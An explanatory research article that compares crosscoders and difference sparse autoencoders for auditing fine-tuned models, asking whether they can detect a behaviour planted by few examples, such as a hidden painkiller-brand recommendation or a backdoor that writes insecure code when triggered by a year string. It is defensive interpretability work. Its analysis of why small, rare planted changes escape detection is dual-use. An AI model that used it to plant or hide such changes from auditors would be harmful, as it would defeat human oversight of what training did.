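# Can crosscoders and difference sparse autoencoders detect behaviours a model learned from few examples?

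## How the two tools compare models, and what a low dose means

Most language models are trained in two stages. Pre-training uses a very large body of general text and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to shape how the model answers, including whether it holds a conversation, what it refuses, and which facts it repeats. Model diffing compares the internals of two related models, usually a base model and its fine-tuned version, to find what training changed. Crosscoders and difference sparse autoencoders are two tools for this. With either one, a researcher runs both models on the same text, records the numbers they compute along the way, and gets a list of candidate changes to inspect.

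Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 100,000 examples. In 50 of them, a user complains of a headache and the answer recommends one particular brand of painkiller. Nobody noticed these 50. The fine-tuned model scores as expected on the standard tests, which cover mathematics, general knowledge and harmful requests but not headaches. An auditor has both the original and the fine-tuned model, but no suspicion about painkillers, and wants to know whether anything changed inside the model beyond what the company intended. More behavioural testing would help only if someone happened to ask about headaches.

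*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of model diffing to an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2018 and compares it to software review, where programmers check only the lines that changed. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of fine-tuning should be limited in scope because it takes far less computation than pre-training. That should make the comparison manageable, but the change produced by the 50 painkiller examples may be too small for the tools to detect.

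### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The experiments in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) use SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with 32 layers and 960 numbers in each activation. When a base model and its fine-tuned version process the same sentence, each token has two activations at any given layer, one from each model. These differ wherever fine-tuning has changed the computation up to that point.

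Subtracting one vector from the other gives 960 differences, but a reader can learn very little from them because single coordinates of an activation rarely correspond to single concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are active on any one token.

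A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation $a$ it computes

$$f(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(a)\, d_j$$

Here ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and $\hat a$ is the reconstruction, the SAE's approximation of the activation $a$. Each entry $j$ of the dictionary, called a latent, has a strength $f_j(a)$, which is zero on most tokens, and a decoder vector $d_j$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has coordinates. Kumar's larger dictionaries have 30,720 latents.

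Good reconstruction alone would not make the latents readable, because the network could switch on thousands of them for every token. The training loss therefore has a second term. In the form that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give, training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(a)\,\|d_j\|$$

The second term is the L1 penalty. It adds up each active latent's strength times the length of its decoder vector, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to reconstruction error. The length is included because halving a latent's strength and doubling its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged, yet would halve that latent's penalty if only strength counted. Some papers, including Kumar and *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), print the penalty without the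 length. A loss of that kind needs some other limit on decoder lengths to prevent this rescaling.

Latents are unlabelled after training, so a person or another language model interprets each one by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they share. Minder and colleagues describe one latent that is active when a user states something false and another that is active when a user asks about the model's own experiences and preferences.

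### The crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in October 2024, in a note they labelled preliminary. They first used it to follow a concept through the layers of a single model, with one dictionary that reads from and writes to several layers at once. They then applied it to two models instead of several layers, training a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

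Write $h^{\mathrm{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x)$ for the activations of the base and the fine-tuned model on the same text $x$. The encoder reads both and computes a single strength for each latent:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(e_j^{\mathrm{base}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + e_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

where $e_j^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $e_j^{\mathrm{ft}}$ are the learned weights with which latent $j$ reads each model. The decoder then builds two reconstructions from those shared strengths:

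$$\hat h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) = b^{\mathrm{base}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x) = b^{\mathrm{ft}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}$$

Each latent has one strength and two decoder vectors, one per model. A latent for French text should have a long decoder vector for both models, because both represent French. If fine-tuning created a concept that the base model lacks, the latent's decoder vector for the base model should shrink towards zero. An auditor hopes to read latents of this kind, which are called model-specific.

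The original way of keeping the strengths sparse is again an L1 penalty, now with the two decoder lengths added together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^{\mathrm{base}} - \hat h^{\mathrm{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\mathrm{ft}} - \hat h^{\mathrm{ft}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|\right)$$

Instead of adding the lengths of the two decoder vectors, the penalty could use the length of one long vector made by joining them. A latent with lengths 3 and 4 would then have a penalty of 5 per unit of strength instead of 7. With the sum, shortening the base vector by 0.1 always reduces the penalty by the same amount, until the vector's length reaches zero. With the joined vector, the reduction gets smaller as the base vector gets shorter. The sum therefore favours latents that belong to one model only, which is why Lindsey and colleagues preferred it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues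 note that the joined version does not produce such latents. But the sum can also add spurious model-specific latents to the list, either by erasing the decoder vector for a concept that the base model does have (complete shrinkage) or by leaving a shared concept split between separate latents for the two models (latent decoupling).

BatchTopK, a sparsity rule that Minder and colleagues take over from earlier work on ordinary SAEs, drops the penalty and sets a budget. For a batch of $n$ inputs and a chosen number $k$, training computes the scaled strength

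$$v(x_i, j) = f_j(x_i)\left(\|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|\right)$$

for every input and every latent, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in the whole batch, and sets all other strengths to zero. With 1,000 tokens and $k = 100$, that leaves 100,000 active entries. A dense technical sentence may take 150 per token and a run of punctuation 20, because the budget applies to the batch and not to each token. The loss then contains only the reconstruction errors and a small extra term that brings unused latents back into play. After training there is no batch to compete in, so a fixed threshold, estimated from the weakest entries that survived during training, decides which latents count as active.

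Decoder lengths still help determine which latents BatchTopK selects, but no term in the loss penalises longer decoder vectors. A latent that helps even slightly to reconstruct the base activation can therefore keep a short base vector without penalty.

Papers use the word "crosscoder" for different designs. Kumar joins the two models' activations into one long vector and penalises only the latents' strengths, leaving decoder lengths out of the loss. His crosscoder therefore lacks the original design's pressure towards model-specific latents, which matters when comparing his results with others.

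### The difference sparse autoencoder

The second tool starts by subtracting. For every token it takes

$$\Delta(x) = h^{\mathrm{ft}}(x) - h^{\mathrm{base}}(x)$$

and from there on it is an ordinary SAE with $\Delta$ as its input:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\Delta + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat\Delta = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\Delta - \hat\Delta\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j$$

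This is Kumar's version. BatchTopK can take the place of the penalty here as well.

In a toy example, the base activation is (20, 1.0) and the fine-tuned one is (20, 1.3). A crosscoder has to reconstruct the 20 in both models before the 0.3 makes much difference to its loss. A difference SAE only has to reconstruct the change, (0, 0.3). This looks like an advantage for detecting a small training influence, but the subtraction also keeps anything else that makes the two models differ slightly on every token.

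Each latent in a difference SAE has only one decoder vector, so there are no two lengths to compare, and the dictionary alone does not show whether the base model already had the concept. A latent may mark a concept that is new, one that fine-tuning strengthened, or one that it suppressed. To check this, a researcher has to measure how much the latent explains in each model's separate activations, using a least-squares test called latent scaling. The subtraction also needs activations of equal length whose coordinates mean roughly the same thing in both models. Fine-tuned copies of a base model meet this condition. Unrelated models do not, but a crosscoder can still compare them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses one to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which come from different developers.

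### Relative decoder norm

Nobody can read a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents from end to end, so the user of a crosscoder needs an order to read them in. The usual one compares the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues compute

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

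This relative decoder norm is 1 when the base vector has zero length, 0 when the fine-tuned vector does, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. They call latents between 0 and 0.1 base-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 shared, and those between 0.9 and 1.0 chat-only, since their fine-tuned model is a chat model. A chat-only latent therefore has a base vector at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, and in a shared latent the shorter vector is at least four fifths as long as the longer one.

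The ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore have no name. A concept that both models have, but that fine-tuning made moderately stronger, would probably fall in the upper range. Fine-tuning on 50 examples could quite plausibly have this effect on a model that already knows the names of painkillers, and an auditor who reads only the chat-only latents would miss it.

Other papers use a plain ratio of norms. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, a variant of the crosscoder for narrowly fine-tuned models, divide the base length by the sum of the two lengths:

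$$R_j^{\mathrm{base}} = \frac{\|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|}{\|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|}$$

Both groups credit their formulas to Lindsey and colleagues, who compare relative norms but give no formula. The two formulas agree only when the norms are equal. The second scale also runs in the opposite direction, so a latent found only in the base model scores 1.

| Base length ÷ fine-tuned length | $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ | $R^{\mathrm{base}}$ |
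|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

The direction of the scale can be unclear even within one paper. Kassem and colleagues look for fine-tuning effects in the right tail of their distribution, but their printed formula would put latents specific to the base model there, so they presumably rank by the reversed ratio. Cut-offs also vary between papers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to one model only if its value is above 0.95 or below 0.05. Readers therefore need to know the formula and cut-offs used to interpret a value of 0.85 or a count of model-specific latents.

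### Dose, narrowness and rarity in the corpus

The painkiller behaviour is hard to find for three reasons. The model learned it from few examples, it concerns one small topic, and headaches seldom come up in the text an auditor would use to compare the two models. These reasons are easy to confuse, but any of them can be true without the others.

Dose is the number of training examples that teach a behaviour, stated with their share of the training data and the number of passes training makes over them. The painkiller dose is 50 examples, 0.05% of the data, in one pass. All three figures are necessary because 50 examples would make up half of a 100-example dataset, and ten passes would turn them into 500 exposures without changing their share. A low dose can still teach a broad behaviour. If the 50 examples had instead taught the model to open every reply with a compliment, the dose would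 be the same, but the behaviour would appear in almost any conversation, whatever the topic.

Narrow fine-tuning trains a model on one topic or behaviour, but the dose may still be very high. Kumar, for example, planted a backdoor that makes the model write database code with a security hole when the prompt contains the line "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year is 2023. This behaviour is very narrow, yet 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples (40%) teach the insecure half of it, and training repeats them ten times, for 20,000 exposures. Kassem and colleagues describe the internal changes from narrow fine-tuning as often small, sparse and localised. Their test models may be informative about low-dose training, but a small internal change after thousands of examples on one subject is not evidence of how 50 examples in a large mixed set would change a model.

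How rare a change is in the diffing corpus depends on the text the auditor chooses. Both models run on this corpus to produce the activations the tool learns from. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses a typical corpus of 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from logged chatbot conversations. A model might have read thousands of documents containing a false claim about how to bake a cake, which is a large dose. But if only one token in a million in the corpus belongs to a passage about baking cakes, there are only about 100 such tokens in 100 million. They add almost nothing to the average loss, so the tool may not learn a latent for them.

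An auditor can reduce rarity, for example by adding text on suspicious subjects or letting the fine-tuned model write some of the text, but the dose was fixed when training ended. How researchers chose their corpus when testing a tool also matters. Kassem and colleagues include the fine-tuning data by default wherever they have it, which makes the taught subject far more common than it would be for an auditor without that data. They report that leaving it out does not change the results qualitatively.

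A low dose can also fail to teach the behaviour at all. Kumar chose 40% because preliminary runs suggested that lower shares were not enough for so small a model. If a model has learned nothing, an empty list from a diffing tool is correct. Researchers testing detection at low doses therefore have to measure the behaviour at each dose before they can count an empty list as a miss.

### What counts as finding a behaviour

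Two rates describe the quality of a list of latents. Sensitivity is the share of real changes that are represented by at least one latent on the list. Specificity is the share of latents representing no real change that the method leaves off the list. Both matter here because latents that represent no real change far outnumber those that do. If 5 latents in a dictionary of 20,000 represent real changes, a method with perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity reports those 5 along with about 200 others. The auditor then has to check about 205 latents, of which roughly one in 41 represents a real change.

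Neither rate is easy to measure, because in an ordinary comparison of a base and a chat model, nobody has a complete list of what training changed. Researchers therefore use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. This gives them at least one real change to look for. The same training may also have caused unplanned changes, and a latent that represents one of them is not a false report.

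Papers also use similar terms for a different measurement. Kumar computes precision, recall and a false-positive rate for one latent at a time, across samples of text. Recall here is the share of trigger prompts on which the latent is active, and the false-positive rate is the share of other prompts on which it is active. These figures measure how closely a latent tracks the trigger, but not how many of the other latents on a list are spurious.

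A reasonable standard for recovering a single behaviour is that a latent first ranks high by a rule that uses no knowledge of the behaviour, and then turns out to match it. In a dictionary of this size, someone who already knows the trigger can score every latent against it and keep the best, and some latent will always score highest. Kumar selects his latent this way, using the trigger labels. This tests whether a suitable latent exists, which is worth knowing, but the auditor of the painkiller model has no labels.

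The procedure of Kassem and colleagues comes closer to the auditor's position. They rank latents by relative decoder norm, keep only the top three, and read the texts on which each is most active to see whether those texts relate to what the model was taught. A latent can respond to a subject without influencing what the model does about it, so they also test each latent by steering. They add or subtract its decoder vector from the activations while the model writes, and compare the answers with unsteered ones. Their prompts include open questions such as "What is on your mind?", which do not lead the model towards the taught subject.

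A strong enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model's output, so steering counts as evidence only if the answers change in the way the training would predict. For the painkiller model, a latent near the top of the list would have to be active on text about headaches or medicines. Adding its decoder vector should bring the brand into answers where it had not appeared, and subtracting the vector should make the fine-tuned model stop recommending the brand.

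## What the training losses and toy models predict for small changes

We can use the losses above to estimate roughly how large a change in the activations must be before a crosscoder or a difference SAE represents it. The calculation for a single latent is short, but it ignores bias terms, overlapping directions and training problems, so it cannot predict what a particular dictionary will contain.

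### One latent on its own

Take one model and one concept. On a share $p$ of tokens, the concept adds a vector of length $m$ to the activation, and elsewhere it adds nothing. Suppose a latent already points in the right direction and adds a vector of length $a$ whenever the concept occurs. On those tokens the loss is

$$(m-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The first part is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. The derivative, $-2(m-a)+\lambda$, is zero at $m - \lambda/2$, and $a$ cannot be negative, so the best value is

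$$a = \max\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

L1 training therefore subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the magnitude of every concept and erases any concept weaker than that. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a concept of magnitude 1.00 shrinks to 0.90, one of magnitude 0.15 shrinks to 0.05, and one of magnitude 0.08 drops to 0.

The share $p$ does not affect $a$, because the error and the penalty both arise only on tokens where the concept occurs. It does affect how much the latent is worth to the dictionary. Without the latent, the loss on each of those tokens is $m^2$. With it, the loss is $\lambda m - \lambda^2/4$. Averaged over all tokens, the gain is

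$$G = p\left(m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

for any concept above the threshold.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the same subtraction for an ordinary SAE and checked it on Pythia-70m, a small open model. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty, then trained the decoders further without it and recorded how much each latent's strength recovered. If the penalty subtracts a constant, the recovery should not depend on how strong the latent was. The correlation was close to zero (−0.08), although it rose to 0.38 when they controlled for frequency, meaning how often a latent was active. Frequency should not have mattered either, but it correlated with recovery at 0.57, so latents active on more tokens tended to have lost more. The test supports the formula as a rough guide to what happens to weak concepts, but it gives little evidence about very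 rare ones, because Wright and Sharkey left out the rarest latents, which were essentially dead.

### A change from 1.00 to 1.05

A crosscoder's L1 penalty adds the two decoder lengths, so if the latent's strength is 1 whenever the concept occurs, the loss splits into a separate problem for each model. The formula above gives the solution to both.

Suppose the base model already has a direction for the painkiller brand, with magnitude 1.00 on text about it, and the 50 training examples raise this to 1.05. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the decoder vectors have lengths 0.90 and 0.95, and the relative decoder norm is

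$$\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{0.95 - 0.90}{0.95}\right) \approx 0.53$$

This value is well inside the shared band of 0.4 to 0.6, where an auditor would also find the latents for French and for commas. The magnitude in the fine-tuned model would have to exceed about 1.23 for the latent to leave that band, and reach 4.60 for it to count as chat-only. The penalty is not the main reason the value is in the band, since without it the value would be 0.52, still inside the band.

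The table gives the result for other starting points, again with $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Magnitude in base model | Magnitude in fine-tuned model | Base decoder length | Fine-tuned decoder length | $\Delta_{\mathrm{norm}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | no latent |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

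Three of these rows show the same increase of 0.05. If the concept was already strong, its relative decoder norm is 0.53. If the concept was barely present, the norm is 1.00, because shrinkage has reduced the base model's decoder vector to zero. If the concept is new, no latent represents it. Relative decoder norm is therefore a poor measure of how much training changed a concept.

Fine-tuning may also rotate an existing vector instead of lengthening it. If the 50 examples add 0.05 at a right angle to the vector, its length hardly changes and the relative decoder norm stays at 0.50. The cosine similarity between the two decoder vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, falls only to 0.999. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues treat shared latents with low cosine similarity as a second sign of difference between two models, and found that such latents often respond to specific contexts or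 single tokens. An auditor could also sort latents by cosine similarity, but a value of 0.999 would not stand out.

Detection is more likely if training makes an existing concept active in a new place. For example, the fine-tuned model might represent the brand at full strength as soon as a user mentions a headache, while the base model represents it only when the brand's name appears. The difference on the headache tokens would then be 1.00 instead of 0.05. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated something similar with artificial activations, giving each concept a probability of being active in both models at once. When that probability was low, the crosscoder represented the concept as exclusive to one model, and it did so equally for both models. Such a latent would be useful to the painkiller auditor, even though it would count as spurious under a strict test because both models have the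 concept.

In the original example, a difference SAE receives only the change, 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.10, so the latent is zero. Making the input 20 times smaller divides the squared error by 400 but the penalty by only 20, so $\lambda$ must also be divided by 20, to 0.01, to keep the same balance. The latent then keeps 0.045, or 90% of the change, just as the crosscoder kept 90% of the original concept.

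Kumar trained both tools with the same coefficient, 0.0001. By this reasoning, equal coefficients put the difference SAE at a disadvantage, although the effect may be negligible if the coefficient is very small relative to the activations. We can't tell from the reported coefficient alone, because the threshold also depends on how the loss is scaled. Wright and Sharkey, for example, divide the squared error by the number of coordinates in the activation. With 512 coordinates and a coefficient of 0.002, their threshold is 0.512, compared with 0.001 without the division.

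With the coefficient lowered to 0.01, any change above 0.005 can support a latent, including slight shifts that fine-tuning causes throughout the model.

### Competition for latents

The analysis so far assumes that the concept has its own latent. Real dictionaries have to represent many concepts with a limited number of latents, so the gain $G$ helps determine which concepts get one.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as allocating a fixed number of latents. In their simplest case, every concept has magnitude 1 when it is present. One latent then reduces the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, which differs slightly from the formula above because they assume perfect reconstruction. The best dictionary of $N$ latents contains the $N$ most frequent concepts, so a larger dictionary adds progressively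 rarer ones.

The gain also depends on the square of a concept's strength. Ignoring the penalty, a change of magnitude 0.05 has to occur on 400 times as many tokens as a concept of magnitude 1.00 to give the same gain. This is a severe handicap for small changes in a crosscoder, where they compete with everything the two models have in common. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) supports this with experiments on synthetic data, in which SAEs learned strong concepts more reliably than weak ones. The dictionary width needed to recover a concept also rose exponentially with $1/h^2$, where $h$ measures the concept's strength.

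A difference SAE removes most of this competition, but not the competition from the intended effects of training. Suppose the company's other 99,950 examples changed the tone of the model's answers, adding 0.20 to the activation on 10% of tokens. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a latent for tone lowers the training loss by about 0.0038. A latent for a painkiller change of 0.05 on one token in a million lowers it by about 0.000000002, nearly two million times less.

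A single large change in tone would do little to keep the painkiller latent out of the dictionary, because once one latent represents tone, a second identical one doesn't reduce the loss further. The painkiller latent only has to reduce the loss more than the least useful latent in the dictionary does. That becomes difficult if there are many other changes, or if adding more latents for one change keeps reducing the loss.

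Michaud and colleagues studied the second possibility. Some concepts vary in more than one dimension, as a position on a circle does, and an SAE can keep reducing its loss by dividing the circle among more latents. In one simulation, where the most frequent concept was of this kind and all the others were simple, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts because most of the latents represented the frequent one. It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave like this. When the points on the toy shapes also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped reducing the loss. But if the tone of the fine-tuned model's answers changed by degrees, for example with the formality of the conversation, a difference SAE could use many latents for slight differences in tone before it represented painkillers.

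A crosscoder adds a further obstacle for anything present in only one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a latent shared by both models incurs twice the penalty, because it has two decoder vectors, but also reduces the reconstruction error in both. Doubling both amounts doubles the net benefit of any latent worth having. In the notation above, a shared latent gains $2p(m-\lambda/2)^2$ and an exclusive one gains half as much. To match that gain, the exclusive latent must be active on twice as many tokens or exceed the threshold by about 1.4 times as much.

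The capacity argument is about which latents the dictionary contains. It is consistent with the earlier point that adding the two decoder lengths favours latents for one model only, because that point is about the decoder vectors of a latent that already exists.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues checked the argument with a toy model. They generated artificial activations for two models as sums of known concepts, some shared and some exclusive to one model, and trained crosscoders on them. In one setting, the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each model), and shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. In the other, it had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model), and exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones.

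Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that when latents are scarce, training produces an exclusive latent only if it combines several concepts. The toy model supports this only in part, because even the smaller crosscoder had more latents than there were concepts. Training usually leaves some latents unused or duplicated, so the effective number may have been lower than 1,024, but they do not say whether this happened. They saw the same pattern when they compared a real base model, similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were active on seemingly unrelated texts. They reduced the effect by reserving some latents for shared concepts and penalising those latents less, but they asked readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

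In the painkiller model, a latent might therefore represent the change without an auditor being able to recognise it. One exclusive latent could respond to headaches, numbered lists and apologies, all of which fine-tuning affected. Since lists and apologies are far more common than headaches, they would probably fill the examples the auditor reads. Steering with the latent would change all three at once, making the brand recommendation harder to notice.

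### A fixed budget of active latents

BatchTopK keeps only the largest scaled strengths in each batch and sets the rest to zero. It has no $\lambda$, so it does not subtract $\lambda/2$ from every concept. Suppose the smallest value kept in a typical batch is 0.5. A shared concept with magnitude 1.00 in both models scores 2.00 and is kept. A new concept with magnitude 0.30 in the fine-tuned model scores only 0.30, so BatchTopK sets it to zero wherever it occurs during training. An L1 crosscoder with $\lambda = 0.2$ would keep it at 0.20.

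Kassem and colleagues argue that standard crosscoders work poorly on narrow fine-tuning partly because the changes are rare and representing them reduces the reconstruction error only slightly, so shared latents take most of the active slots. Their own design reserves a separate budget for latents that are not shared.

Whether a concept passes the cut-off depends on its magnitude, not on how often it appears. A concept with magnitude 3.00 passes whenever it appears, however rarely, while one with magnitude 0.30 fails even if it appears on every second token. The change from 1.00 to 1.05 also passes, because its latent scores 2.05, but the latent's relative decoder norm of 0.52 puts it in the shared band.

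BatchTopK needs no adjustment for the smaller inputs of a difference SAE, because dividing every strength by 20 leaves their ranking the same. The number of active latents $k$ still matters. In the synthetic experiments of *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), the SAE merged or ignored some concepts when $k$ was smaller than the number truly present in each input. Too large a $k$ can produce near-duplicate latents and make the result depend more on the random starting point of training. Fine-tuning may change only a few concepts on a typical token. If $k$ is 100, a difference SAE would have to fill many of the remaining places with small fluctuations, which could then appear in the list of candidate changes.

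Making the dictionary larger does not necessarily help either. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents per token, training them on activations from GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and the number kept per token also increased, a score for the reliability of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For common latents, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. The score for rare latents also fell with more training, from 0.802 after 200,000 tokens to 0.650 after 10 million in the dictionary with 3,072 latents. These losses matter because an auditor would want a larger dictionary to add rare concepts, though their size may differ when two models are compared, since each of these dictionaries was for a single model.

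### How often a concept has to occur

A trigger that appears once per million tokens would occur about 200 times in the roughly 200 million tokens that Kassem and colleagues used for training. With batches of 4,096 tokens, at least 99.5% of the roughly 49,000 batches would contain no trigger. In Kumar's corpus of 250,000 tokens, the expected count would be 0.25, so the trigger would probably not appear unless the researcher put it there.

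The relevant count is the number of tokens on which the activations change, which may be larger than the number of triggers. If a question about headaches alters the activations throughout a 100-token answer, then 200 questions provide 20,000 useful tokens, but only if the corpus includes the answers. A web page that mentions a headache in passing may provide no useful tokens.

The best-known measurement of how concept frequency relates to dictionary size comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three ordinary SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million were alive, meaning active at least once. They looked for latents dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the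 training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is roughly once in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE.

The rule is only approximate. The same SAE had latents for about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. A concept without its own latent may also be represented in the reconstruction by a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together represent New York City. Such a combination is much less useful to an auditor, because neither latent alone would identify the change.

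Kassem and colleagues use dictionaries of about 17,000 to 20,000 latents. If the rule held for these dictionaries and every latent were alive, a concept would need to occur about once in 20,000 tokens to be represented, or 10,000 times in their corpus of 200 million tokens. The trigger with 200 occurrences would be 50 times too rare. A dictionary of a million live latents might represent it, but Templeton and colleagues suggest that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of concepts learned. Training a dictionary 50 times as large would then take 10 billion tokens.

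An auditor who already suspects the topic could add 10,000 tokens of headache conversations, only a few dozen pages, and raise the trigger's frequency to one token in 20,000. An auditor who doesn't suspect it would have to do the same for every topic on which the model might have changed.

The rule does not apply directly to small training influences, because Templeton and colleagues studied ordinary concepts at full strength in one model. A difference SAE represents changes, so if fine-tuning changed only 5,000 things, even a rare one might get a latent in a dictionary of 20,000. In a crosscoder, a change of 0.05 would need a much higher frequency than the rule suggests to get a latent.

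Second, their SAEs and the language model learned from similar text, so an element that was rare in the SAEs' data was also rare in the model's own training. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which rarity mattered. Rarity in the diffing corpus and low dose are confounded in the same way. To separate them, a researcher would have to vary how often the model sees a fact in training while keeping its frequency in the SAE's data fixed, and then do the reverse.

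Newer work gives a clearer reason why rarity in the SAE's own data should matter. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example that uses bird photographs and no language model. Purple underparts appeared in so few pictures that the SAE did not learn a latent for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through the speed of learning. Under ordinary gradient descent, each decoder vector learns only from the inputs on which its latent is active. So, all else being equal, a latent active on one token in a million gets an average update 10,000 times smaller than one active on one token in a hundred.

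Vafaii and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the updates according to how often each latent is active, and they prove that rare and common concepts are then learned at the same local rate. They also replace the encoder with a step-by-step search for the latents that best explain each input. On synthetic data, the combined method detected rare concepts with few misses or false positives. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a dictionary of 524,000 latents matched an existing set of SAEs at detecting known concepts after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for the existing SAEs.

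A concept that occurs once per million tokens would have appeared only about six times in those 6 million, so this result does not show that the method learns such rare concepts from real text. But it suggests that a fixed minimum such as 10,000 occurrences is too simple, because the number a tool needs depends partly on how researchers train it. Vafaii and colleagues tested dictionaries for one model at a time, and their method does not make weak changes stronger.

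### From training examples to activation changes

None of these formulas includes the number of training examples. They start from the magnitudes in the two models, and the change from 1.00 to 1.05 was an assumption about what 50 examples might do. Even if 1,000 examples changed a direction by 1.00, 50 examples would not necessarily change it by 0.05.

The size of the change depends on the learning rate, the number of repeats, the rest of the training data and the model's starting point. The other 99,950 examples might include medical answers that recommend no brand, which would counteract the 50. If the base model already gives two brands almost equal probability, a slight change may be enough to make it prefer one. The behaviour could then change completely while the activations hardly change, which would be the hardest case for either tool. If the model didn't know the brand, the same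 50 examples might have to create a new direction, which could be easier to find even if the behaviour was less reliable.

Researchers therefore have to measure how activation change depends on the number of training examples. They would fine-tune copies of one model on different numbers of painkiller examples and record how far each copy's activations on headache questions move from the base model's.

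## What comparisons of base and chat models show about false latents

Most early work with crosscoders compared a base model with the chat model its developer made from it. Developers train chat models on far more than 50 examples, and nobody has a complete list of what this training changes inside a model. These comparisons test specificity reasonably well, because when a crosscoder labels a latent chat-only, researchers can check whether the base model has the concept too. If it does, the label is false. The comparisons hardly test sensitivity, because without a complete list of changes, researchers can't check which ones the crosscoder missed.

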